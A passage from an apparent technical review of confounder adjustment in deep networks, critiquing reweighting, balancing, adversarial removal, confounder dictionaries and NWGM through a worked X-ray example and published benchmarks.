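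On a test set with equal numbers of every combination of attribute and gender, the appended vector raised accuracy for "blond" from 78.8% to 91.5%. It also cut the gap between men and women in how often the network predicted the attribute for people with the same true label, from 40.8 to 10.1 points. For "attractive", accuracy rose only from 76.7% to 77.3%, and the gap fell only from 26.2 to 24.1 points. Swapping the vector changed the predicted probability by 0.26 on average in the "blond" task and by 0.01 in the "attractive" task, so in the second task the network was still using gender information from the face.

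Zhang, Sang and colleagues then made the vectors trainable and added a training objective that rewards the network for relying on them. This brought accuracy for "attractive" to 80.5% and the gap to 5.2 points. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy on the balanced test set rose from 79.7% to 85.2%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at about 86%. Averaging over a recorded confounder therefore works only if the network has learned the confounder's contribution from the record. Swapping the recorded value is an easy way to check this.

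### Weighting the examples

The first section reached 0.50 by counting each image 1/P(M|c) times. For training a network, the more convenient weight is P(m)/P(m|c), which also keeps the frequency of each value of M unchanged. With these weights, the distribution of the training data becomes

P_w(a,m,c) = P(a|m,c) P(m|c) P(c) × P(m)/P(m|c) = P(a|m,c) P(m) P(c)

In the weighted data M and C are independent, as they would be in a randomised experiment. Summing over c and dividing by P_w(m), which equals P(m), gives

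P_w(a|m) = Σ_c P(a|m,c) P(c) = P(a|do(m))

Half of all the X-rays have the opacity feature, but the share is 0.8 in Hospital 1 and 0.2 in Hospital 0. An image with the feature therefore gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if it comes from Hospital 1 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it comes from Hospital 0. The 280 pneumonia images with the feature from Hospital 1 then count as 175, and the 30 from Hospital 0 count as 75. The weighted total of images with the feature is still 500, so their adjusted pneumonia rate is 250/500 = 0.50. To train a network with these weights, the analyst multiplies each example's loss by its weight. Training requires the hospital label, but using the trained network does not. Doubly robust estimators combine such weights with a fitted model of P(A|M,c).

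This works for a single yes-or-no feature but not for a whole representation, such as the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Almost no vector occurs twice, so counting cannot give P(m|c), and the vectors also change throughout training. Bayes' rule offers a way around the counting, because

P(m)/P(m|c) = P(c)/P(c|m)

The right-hand side requires only a classifier that predicts the hospital from M. But if M reveals the hospital, the classifier gives one hospital a probability near 1 for almost every image. With two hospitals of equal size, almost all the weights are then close to 0.5, and weighting images equally changes nothing. An image whose true hospital gets a probability of 0.001, however, has a weight of 500.

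Learned representations often encode the confounder. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained a network on images of digits with a strip of red or blue noise whose colour correlated with the label. They could recover the colour from the network's last hidden layer with an accuracy of 0.996.

### Balancing labels against the confounder

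Practitioners usually balance the label against the confounder instead, because both take few values and are easy to count. The weight is P(a)/P(a|c), and the weighted distribution is

P_b(a,m,c) = P(m|a,c) P(a) P(c)

The weights P(label)/P(label|c) make the label and the confounder independent, whereas the weights P(m)/P(m|c) make the representation and the confounder independent. In the X-ray data, 40% of all images have the pneumonia label, compared with 66% in Hospital 1 and 14% in Hospital 0. A pneumonia image therefore gets the weight 0.4/0.66 = 0.61 in Hospital 1 and 0.4/0.14 = 2.86 in Hospital 0. The weighted share of pneumonia labels is 0.495 among images with the feature and 0.299 among those without it.

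These figures exactly match the earlier results from Bayes' rule for the graph in which the label causes the image, because balancing is another way to compute that formula. Here they are close to the backdoor values of 0.50 and 0.30, but balanced and backdoor values can differ widely, as in the earlier example with pneumonia rates of 90% and 10%.

Many benchmark studies go further and make every combination of label and confounder equally large, often by discarding images. The smallest group in the X-ray data is the 70 pneumonia images from Hospital 0, so this would leave 280 of the 1,000 images. It would also raise the share of pneumonia labels to one half and change the predictions to about 0.60 and 0.39. Anyone who wants usable probabilities would have to correct these predictions for the real frequency of the disease.

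Schrouff and colleagues showed that, under two conditions on the original data, balancing gives an optimal predictor whose error stays the same when the link between label and confounder changes. Among cases with the same label, the useful part of the input must be independent of the confounder. Given the confounder, the rest of the input must be independent of both the label and the useful part. Tasks in which the label causes the image generally meet these conditions if the link between label and confounder is purely spurious, but tasks in which the input causes the label generally do not.

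Experiments tested this on altered datasets, evaluating each network on data without the association. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and confounder.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | original | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits with coloured noise | balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Helpfulness of reviews, with altered words | balanced on the label only | 0.558 | 0.092 |
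| Helpfulness of reviews, with altered words | balanced on label and confounder | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Digits with a second confounder | balanced on the first only | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits whose noise colour depends on label and confounder | balanced | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Balancing worked well in the digit task, where the label causes the image. In the review task, where the text causes the label, balancing raised worst-group accuracy, but the network's accuracy on its own training distribution fell from 0.658 to 0.574. The label in this task is a collider, influenced by both the text and whatever links the label to the confounder, so weighting by it makes the useful part of the text correlate with the confounder. Schrouff and colleagues also tried a penalty that forces the predictions to be independent of the confounder. This made the error stable on the original reviews. On the balanced reviews,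 a medium penalty made the error less stable, because it removed the part of the useful text that now correlated with the confounder.

In CelebA, about half of the women and 7% of the men have blond hair. Training on a balanced sample of 4,096 photographs raised worst-group accuracy for blond hair from 0.314 to 0.674, and starting from a pretrained network raised it to 0.726, compared with an overall accuracy of 0.874. A penalty for dependence on gender, applied to the original data, lowered worst-group accuracy to 0.146. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another confounder explains the remaining gap.

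### Removing the confounder from the features

Another approach leaves the examples alone and changes M. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, does this with ordinary linear regression:

1. Train the network as usual and take the values in its last hidden layer as the features M_1, M_2 and so on.
2. In the training set, regress each feature on the label and the confounder together: M_j = μ_j + β_j A + γ_j C + residual.
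3. Subtract γ_j C from the feature in the training and test sets, using the γ_j from the training set for both.
4. Fit a new logistic regression on the adjusted features.

If step 2 left out the label and regressed the opacity feature on the hospital alone, γ would be 0.6, the full gap between the hospitals. With the label included, γ is about 0.5. The other 0.1 of the gap arises because Hospital 1 has more pneumonia, and the adjusted feature should keep that part.

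The regression removes only a constant shift between the hospitals. After subtraction, the feature takes the values 0.5 and −0.5 in Hospital 1 and 1 and 0 in Hospital 0, so a flexible classifier could still tell the hospitals apart. Chaibub Neto argues that a linear correction is enough for the last layer of an accurate network, because training has shaped these features for a linear classifier. Unlike fit-then-average, the method also needs the confounder for every test case.

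The experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the label "0" for the digits 0 to 4 and "1" for 5 to 9. The colour matched the label in 98% of the training images, and this share fell to 10% across the test sets. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary network steadily lost accuracy as the share fell, while the adjusted classifier stayed accurate. The adjusted classifier was less accurate than the ordinary network when the test colours followed the training pattern, because colour was then a useful clue. Under strong shifts, the accuracy of a network trained on balanced data was between that of the other two. The adjusted classifier had an advantage over the balanced network because its regression used the colour of each test image and the balanced network did not.

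Chaibub Neto proposes a check that also works for other adjustment methods. If the adjustment has succeeded, the prediction should be independent of the confounder among cases with the same label. In the experiment, the partial correlation between prediction and colour given the label was close to zero with the regression and far from zero without it.

Adversarial training removes the confounder while the network is still learning. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict C from M, and the main network learns to predict A while making the adversary fail. In symbols, the main network minimises

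L_A − λ L_C

where L_A is its own prediction error, L_C is the adversary's error and λ sets the balance between them. If the training succeeds, M carries no information about C that the adversary can use, including non-linear patterns that a regression would miss.

Adversarial training does a lot of damage when C and A correlate for good reasons. Suppose the opacity feature were a perfect sign of pneumonia, present in exactly the 400 images with the label. The feature would be unbiased, but it would be present in 66% of the images from Hospital 1 and 14% of those from Hospital 0, and an adversary could use it to guess the hospital correctly for 760 of the 1,000 images. Training against that adversary would degrade a perfect feature. Chaibub Neto's regression would not change it, because the label explains it completely and γ is zero. Training against an adversary that is given the label as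 well as M would not change it either.

Whether there is a good reason for the correlation depends on how the data arose. In the clinical notes of Ding and colleagues, the difference between the sites came mainly from sampling, so removing it loses little. But if a specialist hospital really treats sicker patients, removing the difference discards information that doctors there would want to use.

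Zhang, Sang and colleagues included an adversarial method among their baselines. For the "attractive" label in CelebA, it reduced the gap between men and women from 26.2 to 11.6 points, but accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 81.8% to 75.5%. On UTKFace, another face dataset, the task was to recognise gender without relying on ethnicity, and the method cut accuracy from 88.8% to 75.3% and widened the gap between ethnic groups from 15.7 to 27.9 points.

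Some recent methods use recorded metadata to normalise the features. *Artemis* (2026), a brain-imaging method, turns each subject's demographic data into a vector for each brain region and subtracts a stored population average, which is fixed after training as in batch normalisation. The centred vector controls a gate that can shrink individual features of the region. Training on the main task is supposed to make the gate suppress features that demographics explain, but the task loss alone only weakly encourages this, because a feature that reflects age still helps to predict the training labels if age and diagnosis correlate. The prediction also still depends on the subject's own demographics through the gate, so it is not the average over P(c) in the backdoor formula.

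### When one cell is empty

All these procedures return a number even when overlap fails, and the numbers can differ widely. Suppose Hospital 0 supplied 500 X-rays, all without the opacity feature, and 50 of them were labelled pneumonia. Hospital 1's data are unchanged. The backdoor formula for images with the feature is now 0.7 × 0.5 + r × 0.5, where r is the unknown rate of pneumonia labels among images with the feature in Hospital 0. Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, the data only narrow P(A = 1|do(M = 1)) to between 0.35 and 0.85.

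| Procedure | Result for M = 1 | Implied value of r |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of P(A,M,c)/P(M\|c) over the cells with data | 0.35 | 0 |
| Training with the weights P(m)/P(m\|c) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Linear regression on M and C, then averaging | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Logistic regression on M and C, then averaging | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The two regressions fit the three remaining cells perfectly and differ only in how they extrapolate to the empty one. More X-rays from the same hospitals would not help, because the cell would stay empty. The analyst can report the effect for Hospital 1 alone, which is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, or find images from Hospital 0 that show opacities.

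Balancing labels against hospitals gives 0.42 here with no sign of a problem, because both hospitals still have images with and without the pneumonia label. The overlap condition for this method fails when a hospital has no pneumonia cases. An adversary would push the network to drop the opacity feature, because every image with that feature now comes from Hospital 1.

### Worst-group accuracy in recent experiments

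Waterbirds, a common benchmark for these methods, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Most training pictures show the bird on its usual background. The group with the lowest accuracy is typically water birds on land. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the network on all the data, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on held-out examples with equal numbers from every group. Only the held-out examples need confounder labels.

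Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared DFR with other ways to fit the last layer on the same frozen ResNet-50 features. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) does not use group records and gives more weight to examples that the ordinary network gets wrong. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, beside the published values the paper lists for comparison.

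| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, published | CelebA | CelebA, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.510 | 0.726 | 0.416 | 0.472 |
| Balanced subsampling | 0.632 | – | 0.753 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.654 | 0.914 | 0.757 | 0.889 |
| AFR | 0.686 | 0.904 | 0.434 | 0.820 |
| DFR | 0.812 | 0.929 | 0.851 | 0.883 |

All the methods that use the recorded groups improved on ordinary training, and DFR did best on both datasets. The new figures are well below the published ones, partly because Octadion and colleagues refitted only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training setup. Their AFR runs on CelebA also broke down. The differences between the columns show how much worst-group accuracy depends on the features, which refitting the last layer cannot improve.

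DFR's gain could come from the balanced data or from the two-stage training. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested these separately on two image and two text datasets. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, independently in the main training set and the held-out set. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary network on the held-out examples. Refitting the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When the two sets were equally balanced, refitting gave no improvement.

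They conclude that AFR also works mainly by balancing the groups implicitly, since the examples it emphasises tend to come from minority groups. Equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, fell as the groups approached equal size.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for text in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. Their software creates training and test sets in which the correlation between data source and label differs by a chosen amount, and includes 19 training methods, among them backdoor adjustment, resampling, adversarial training, GroupDRO and DFR. Removing the correlation from the training data remained a strong baseline.

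A recorded confounder is also useful after training. Octadion and colleagues studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels, with a threshold chosen so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. In one setting on Waterbirds, a single threshold gave sets that contained the true label for 89% of all test images but 51% of images of water birds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group raised this percentage, called coverage, by up to 34.5 percentage points in the worst group without retraining. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 35.8 points with a single threshold and by at most 2.4 points with separate ones. Separate thresholds require the background of each new image, either recorded or predicted.

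## Building a set of confounder values when none is recorded

The methods in the previous section need a recorded confounder, at least during training, but most datasets don't include one. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021), a paper about finding the part of an image that a phrase describes, concludes that anyone who cannot observe all the confounders needs substitutes for them. The usual substitute is a confounder dictionary, a fixed matrix whose rows are vectors, each representing one value of C. Other methods sort the training examples into artificial strata.

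A recorded hospital works as the confounder C because every X-ray comes from exactly one hospital, the hospital precedes both the image and the label, and holding it fixed blocks the backdoor path. A constructed confounder value can violate any of these conditions.

### Other objects in the picture

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, built a dictionary that later papers adapted. They trained a network on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects from 80 classes, to predict the class of one object from the features of another in the same photograph. For example, M might be the features of a toilet and A the label "person".

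Wang and colleagues treated the other objects in an image as the confounder. They ran a pretrained object detector on every labelled object and averaged the feature vectors within each class. The averages form a dictionary of 80 rows, one per class, with 1,024 numbers in each row, and it stays fixed during training. For Open Images, a larger collection, the dictionary has 500 rows. P(c) is the frequency of class c in the dataset.

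In MS-COCO, photographs with a toilet often show a sink but rarely a chair, so P(person|toilet) depends mostly on pictures with sinks. The backdoor formula instead weights sinks and chairs by their overall frequency, which raises the probability of a person. Wang and colleagues describe this as borrowing objects from other images and putting them next to the toilet.

However, a photograph can belong to more than one of the 80 classes, such as sink and toothbrush, so the classes are not strata. A proper stratum would be a combination of present and absent objects, and 80 classes have about 10²⁴ combinations. Overlap also fails for some single classes. The plots Wang and colleagues made for toilets omit every class that never appears with one, because the data contain no rate for such a pair. The dictionary covers the same 80 classes as the labels, so one row is always the average of the class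 the network has to predict.

Wang and colleagues admit that some confounders, such as the scene, are not objects, but argue that objects are "partially observed children of the unobserved confounder". For example, a stop sign may be a child of "transportation", and a toaster and a refrigerator may be children of "kitchen".

A child of the confounder does not lie on the backdoor path, so adjusting for it helps only to the extent that it indicates the confounder's value. The hospital record that was wrong for one X-ray in five is a child of the true hospital, and adjusting for it gave a difference of 0.38, while the true effect was 0.20. The presence of a refrigerator is probably a worse indicator of "kitchen", because many pictures of kitchens don't show one.

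Several children of a confounder can together reveal more about it than one child can. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which Wang and Blei proposed in 2019. If a treatment has many components, the dependence among them may come from hidden variables that influence several at once. The analyst estimates those variables from the dependence and adjusts for the estimate. To justify the adjustment, the 2026 paper adds the explicit condition that the remaining variation in the treatments is exogenous (roughly, unrelated to the outcome by any other route). The object dictionary instead averages over the children one by one, without inferring which kind of scene a picture shows. Wang and colleagues cite work by Alexander D'Amour in their defence, and its title includes the phrase "two cautionary failure cases".

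Adjusting for objects can also remove associations the network should learn. Wang and colleagues want it to learn that a keyboard and a mouse belong together as parts of a computer, rather than that both go with tables. But the computer is a common cause of the keyboard and the mouse appearing in the picture, just as the table might be, so adjusting for the computer would remove the association they hope to keep.

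### Screening out colliders

Some objects may be colliders. A frisbee, for instance, may be in a photograph because a person and a dog are both there.

Wang and colleagues tried to detect such cases with the neural causation coefficient, a network that estimates which of two variables causes the other. To make its training data, a program draws values of a cause from a mixture of one to five bell curves, passes them through a random smooth curve and adds noise to get the effect. The network learns to classify each set of paired values as "causal", "anticausal" or "no causation".

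Before the main training, Wang and colleagues applied the coefficient to the detector's object features. They discarded training samples in which both objects seemed to cause the dictionary entry, using a threshold of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They removed only a few samples because they expected large errors on real image features.

Caution about identifying colliders from object features is justified, since nobody knows the true causal directions between the objects and so the errors can't be measured. The features describe what a dog and a frisbee look like, which gives little evidence of why both are in the picture. Discarding samples is also the wrong remedy, because whether a frisbee is a collider depends on how such scenes come about in general, and its row stays in the confounder dictionary whichever samples are removed.

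### Clusters of scenes

In *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated the scene as the confounder. Their task is to recognise the emotion of one person in a photograph, and they noticed that pictures with a lot of vegetation nearly always have positive labels. Among the most frequent scene categories in EMOTIC, a dataset of people in everyday surroundings, about 40% of those for anger and 45% of those for happiness occurred only with the emotion or only without it. If everyone in a scene stratum is labelled "happy", the rate of that label is 1 whatever a person's face looks like, so the stratum gives no information about the effect of the face.

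They built the dictionary in four steps:

1. Mask the person whose emotion the network should recognise.
2. Pass the rest of the image through a network pretrained to recognise places, which gives a vector of 2,048 numbers.
3. Group the vectors of all training images with K-means++, a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Store the average vector of each cluster as one row.

The default size is 256 rows for EMOTIC and for GroupWalk, a set of street videos, and 128 for CAER-S, a set of stills from television shows. P(c) is the share of training images in cluster c.

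These clusters are real strata, because each image belongs to exactly one and the images in each can be counted. Without the mask, the person's appearance would shape the clusters, making C partly an effect of the features under study, which the backdoor criterion forbids.

It is less certain what the clusters represent. GroupWalk consists of 45 videos from stationary cameras in eight settings, so most of its 256 clusters probably differ in passers-by or lighting rather than in place. Yang and colleagues also attribute part of the bias to the annotators, who guessed the emotions subjectively, but if two annotators with different habits label the same park, their labels fall in the same cluster.

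The larger problem is that the surroundings are also evidence, since a party does suggest that someone is happy. Yang and colleagues therefore want to keep the path in their causal graph that runs from the image through its context features to the prediction. A cluster of context features is a coarse version of this mediator, so adjusting for it removes part of the wanted effect. The data don't show how much of the link between parties and happiness comes from how the guests feel and how much from how annotators label them.

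The researcher's causal graph, not the clustering, determines whether a variable is labeled a confounder or a mediator. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) also applies K-means to the features of all training samples, but treats one of the resulting dictionaries as values of a mediator for the front-door formula.

### Parts of the network

Yue and colleagues treat pretrained knowledge as the confounder and make its strata in two ways. One, feature-wise adjustment, divides the dimensions of M into equal blocks, for example the 512 outputs of a small image network into eight blocks of 64. The classifier makes one prediction from each block, ignoring values that are almost zero, and the final prediction is the plain average, so each of the eight blocks has a prior of 1/8.

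Here the supposed value of C is a set of positions in the vector M. Every image has all eight blocks, so the blocks do not divide the images into groups, and the prior of 1/8 is not the share of images in any group. Each block gives P(A|part of M), but the formula requires P(A|M,c). The average is an ensemble of classifiers that each use a different subset of the features. Yue and colleagues compare it to multi-head attention, the component of transformer networks that processes several blocks of features in parallel.

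An ensemble can make predictions steadier, especially with one or five examples per class, but it does not remove confounding. Suppose one block contains the opacity feature from the two-hospital example and another contains the letter printed on every X-ray from Hospital 1. For an image with an opacity, the classifier on the opacity block gives 0.62, and the classifier on the letter block gives 0.66 with the letter and 0.14 without it. Averaging the two classifiers gives 0.64 with the letter and 0.38 without it, while the backdoor formula gives 0.50 in both cases.

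The class-wise adjustment uses the classes of the pretraining data as strata, 64 of them for the miniImageNet benchmark, with a prior of 1/64 each. For each class, Yue and colleagues multiply the mean feature vector by the pretrained network's probability that the new image belongs to that class, and append the result to M. Their example is a school bus, which the network represents by its similarity to classes such as "ashcan", "unicycle" and "sign".

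Only the pretraining images fall into these 64 strata, because few-shot tasks use classes that were absent from pretraining. The appended vector also depends on the image, so it is the mediator B in the graph of Yue and colleagues. The adjustment describes the image to the classifier in terms of the pretraining classes, which may well help when examples are scarce, but it does not hold a common cause fixed.

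### Stored answers

Zou, Jia and Bao (2025), in *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, worked on multiple-choice questions about film scenes, where a model must pick an answer and then a reason for it. They suspected two confounders. The question and the correct answer often share words, and certain verbs in a question make certain words in the answer more likely. Their dictionary consists of 1,000 correct answers drawn at random from the training set, each encoded by the language model BERT as a 512-dimensional vector. They built a corresponding one for the reasons. They don't estimate a prior from counts. The random draw would give each row a weight of 1/1,000, but the network weights the rows by their similarity to the current input.

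A correct answer is a value of A, and adjusting for the outcome goes badly wrong. If C were the label itself, P(A = 1|M,c) would be 1 in the stratum of positive cases and 0 in the other, whatever M is. For the 1,000 X-rays, the backdoor formula would return

1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.40

with or without the opacity feature, so every effect of M would disappear. The dictionary avoids this collapse only because its answers belong to other questions. But then the rows have no connection to the current case, and the network can use them simply as a store of typical answers.

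The stored answers also don't capture the bias that Zou and colleagues describe, a link between the wording of a question and the wording of its answer, because they are stored without their questions. Zou and colleagues grouped the questions in their test data by verb. These groups come closer to a confounder, since the verb precedes the answer and every question that has a verb can be assigned to a group. Overlap would still be poor, because the verb is also part of the network's input.

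To simplify the formula, Zou and colleagues assume that M and C are independent. An intervention on M would make them independent, but if they were already independent in the training data, there would be no confounding to remove.

### Dictionaries that change during training

In *CouCE*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train networks for image retrieval, where pictures of the same bird species or car model should have similar vectors. The confounder is the background, since many water birds appear in wetlands. Their dictionary of confounder values is a queue of the 2,048 most recent image vectors, enough to cover about a third of the 5,864 training images in the bird dataset.

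The vectors describe whole images, bird included. To keep mainly the background, Yuan and colleagues multiply each channel (each of the 512 numbers in a vector) by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(within-class variance / between-class variance − 1)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They reason that the background varies within a species but little between species. A background that is equally common in all species cannot confound anything, however. The harmful one is the wetland that appears mostly with one species, and it varies between species for exactly that reason. The table applies the formula to three invented channels and two equally common species.

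| Channel | Within-class variance | Between-class variance | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy sky, in half of the pictures of each species | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wetland, in 90% of the pictures of one species and 10% of the other | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Beak shape, in all pictures of one species and none of the other | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The gate lets features of the harmless sky into the queue in full, but it treats features of the wetland much like those of the beak. Yuan and colleagues expect the gate to be near 0 for channels that distinguish species, but with their threshold of 1 it cannot fall below 0.27 for any channel that varies noticeably.

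The prior also differs from the one in the formula. Yuan and colleagues write that the weights on the rows approximate P(c|m), the factor that backdoor adjustment replaces with P(c). A penalty then pushes each image's vector to be perpendicular to the weighted rows, so the network never averages predictions over backgrounds. This resembles removing a recorded confounder from the features, except that the confounder's values are guessed.

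Some researchers train the dictionary itself. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) treats trainable vectors, called prompt keys, as states of the confounder, and argues that attention over them can simulate the sum over c. Training changes the keys to improve the objective. Without a record of lighting or scene to compare them with, nothing ensures that a key represents a common cause.

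### Learned splits and over-adjustment

*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* starts from datasets with recorded contexts. NICO, for example, contains photographs of animals with labels such as "on grass" or "in water". Some combinations hardly exist, like fish in the sky, so researchers merge contexts into larger splits until every class occurs in each split. They then train the network to predict in the same way in all splits, giving each of the m splits a prior of 1/m.

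Merging can cause over-adjustment. If one split contains the pictures with sky and grass, and all the birds in the sky have open wings, the split represents open wings as well as the scene. A network trained to ignore everything specific to the split also learns to ignore wings, even though they help identify birds.

The paper's derivation treats the wing as a mediator B between the image and the label. It expands the backdoor formula with the law of total probability:

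Σ_c P(A|M,c) P(c) = Σ_c Σ_b P(A|M,c,b) P(b|M,c) P(c)

If B is independent of C given M, then P(b|M,c) equals P(b|M), which the paper treats as the correct case. If the splits mix scenes and wings, the two probabilities differ, and the paper concludes that the estimate is false.

The conclusion about mixed splits is right, but this argument does not establish it. The two sides of the equation are always equal, so the version with P(b|M,c) is correct whenever C satisfies the backdoor criterion. The error comes from adjusting for a split that includes the mediator. Fixing both c and b gives

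Σ_c Σ_b P(A|M,c,b) P(b,c)

in which the weight of b no longer depends on M, so the effect that runs through the wing disappears. Suppose that M equals 1 for half of the pictures, and that a wing is visible in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. Let 90% of pictures with a visible wing have the label "bird" and 10% of those without, regardless of anything else. The label's probability is then 0.74 for M = 1 and 0.26 for M = 0, an effect of 0.48. Adjusting for splits that separate visible from hidden wings gives 0.50 for both, an effect of zero.

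The paper's remedy, a module called CaaM, learns the splits without any context labels:

1. An attention map selects the features that should be causal, and its complement selects the confounding ones. Where the first map has the value 0.9, the second has 0.1.
2. An adversary assigns each training image to one of m splits, so that the link between the confounding features and the label differs as much as possible from split to split. Four splits worked best.
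3. The network trains its causal features to predict in the same way in every split, and the cycle starts again with a new set of splits.

The weights are 1/m within each round, and the paper sums over the rounds, so the weights total N over N rounds instead of 1. Its appendix explains that summing the ordinary training losses over the splits would act just like conventional training. The method differs from conventional training because it penalizes differences between the classifiers that fit each split.

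A split that an adversary chooses in this way depends on the label, so it is not a value of a common cause. In the X-ray example with the printed letter, an adversary with two splits would tend to separate the 760 images in which the letter matches the label (letter and pneumonia, or neither) from the 240 in which it does not. This split is a collider, a common effect of the hospital and the label. Applying the backdoor formula with the true shares of 0.76 and 0.24 gives 0.66 with the opacity feature and 0.20 without it. The difference of 0.46 is slightly worse than the unadjusted 0.44.

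With CaaM's equal weights, the same splits give 0.50 and 0.28, close to the correct 0.50 and 0.30. Equal weights make the 240 mismatched images count as much as the 760 matched ones, which weakens the link between letter and label much as balancing labels against hospitals does. Learned splits may therefore help for the same reasons as balancing and can fail in the same cases. They can also lead to over-adjustment. For example, if perched birds hide their wings, the link between wings and the label "bird" varies from picture to picture, and the adversary could treat the wing as a confounding feature.

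## Averaging over confounder values inside the network

A confounder dictionary supplies values of c, but the network still has to average its predictions over them. The last layer of a typical classifier computes one score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no label, one logit and the sigmoid function do the same job. Let f(m,c) stand for the logits that a network computes from a representation m and a dictionary row c, and f_a(m,c) for the logit of label a. The backdoor formula then becomes

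P(a|do(m)) = Σ_c P(c) softmax_a(f(m,c))

where softmax_a(f) = exp(f_a) / Σ_j exp(f_j), with the sum running over all labels j.

### The cost of the exact sum

Computing the sum exactly takes one pass through the network for every value of c. Yang and colleagues approximate it for this reason. In *Dual Causal Inference*, a paper on answering questions about medical images, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the exact computation prohibitive. Their formula sums over pairs of a visual and a textual confounder, so the number of passes is the product of the two dictionary sizes.

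The amount of computation depends on where c enters the network. If c enters in the first layers, the 256 rows of Yang and colleagues' dictionary require 256 full passes per photograph. In their design, the dictionary enters only after the image network has finished, so the image network would run once and only the last step would repeat. With 256 rows and the 26 emotion labels of EMOTIC, that step produces 6,656 logits per person, which takes far less computation than running a deep image network.

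Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, compute the full sum over confounder values. Their network diagnoses skin lesions from magnified photographs. It learns 50 vectors meant to represent imaging artefacts, combines the lesion's features with each vector in turn, and takes the plain average of the 50 softmax outputs. They call this step NWGM, although NWGM is an approximation used to avoid computing such an average.

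### Drawing values at random

A network can also estimate the sum over confounder values from a random sample of them. *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (2023) describes the standard form of this method, which uses triplets of treatment, outcome and confounder. The analyst fits models of P(A|M,c) and P(c), draws many values of c from the second, and averages the first model's predictions over them.

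Nie and colleagues also approximate the sum by random sampling, in their work on chest X-rays. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, use sampling during training. Their inputs are graphs in the sense of nodes joined by edges, such as molecules. A nitrogen dioxide group can make a molecule mutagenic, but if most mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, a network may rely on the rings. The method has three steps:

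1. An attention module splits each node and edge between a "causal" part of the graph and a "trivial" part, with shares that add up to 1.
2. Two branches turn the parts into vectors. One training objective makes the causal vector predict the label, and another pushes the prediction from the trivial vector towards equal probabilities for all labels.
3. The network adds the trivial vector of a randomly chosen graph to each causal vector, and a classifier learns to predict the label of the graph that supplied the causal vector.

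Sui and colleagues add vectors because recombining the graphs could break constraints such as the valency rules of chemistry. When they added the vectors without shuffling them, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above that of the plain graph network. The random pairing therefore improves accuracy, but the labels used in step 3 prevent it from computing the backdoor formula, as the last part of this section explains.

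### Moving the average inside the softmax

The normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM) needs only a single pass because it replaces Σ_c P(c) softmax(f(m,c)) with softmax(f(m, c̄)), where c̄ = Σ_c P(c) c is the average row of the dictionary. This replacement changes the formula in two ways, which need separate justifications.

One change moves the average inside the softmax. Instead of the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, take their geometric mean, with P(c) as the exponents:

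G_a = Π_c [softmax_a(f(m,c))]^P(c)

Here Π_c means a product over all values of c. The numbers G_a do not add up to 1, so divide each by their total. Every softmax has a denominator that is the same for all labels, so the denominators cancel, which leaves

G_a / Σ_j G_j = exp(Σ_c P(c) f_a(m,c)) / Σ_j exp(Σ_c P(c) f_j(m,c)) = softmax_a(Σ_c P(c) f(m,c))

*Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) gives this derivation in full. The algebra is exact, but the result is approximate because the derivation replaces the arithmetic mean in the backdoor formula with a geometric mean.

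The other change moves the average inside the logit function:

Σ_c P(c) f(m,c) = f(m, c̄)

This holds exactly if the logits are linear in c, for example if the network adds a linear function of c to a function of m.

Suppose a yes-or-no label has a logit of 3 for one value of c and −1 for another, and both values are equally common. The sigmoid turns the logits into 0.953 and 0.269, which average 0.611. Averaging the logits first gives 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.731. This gap comes entirely from moving the average inside the softmax, so it remains even when the logits are linear.

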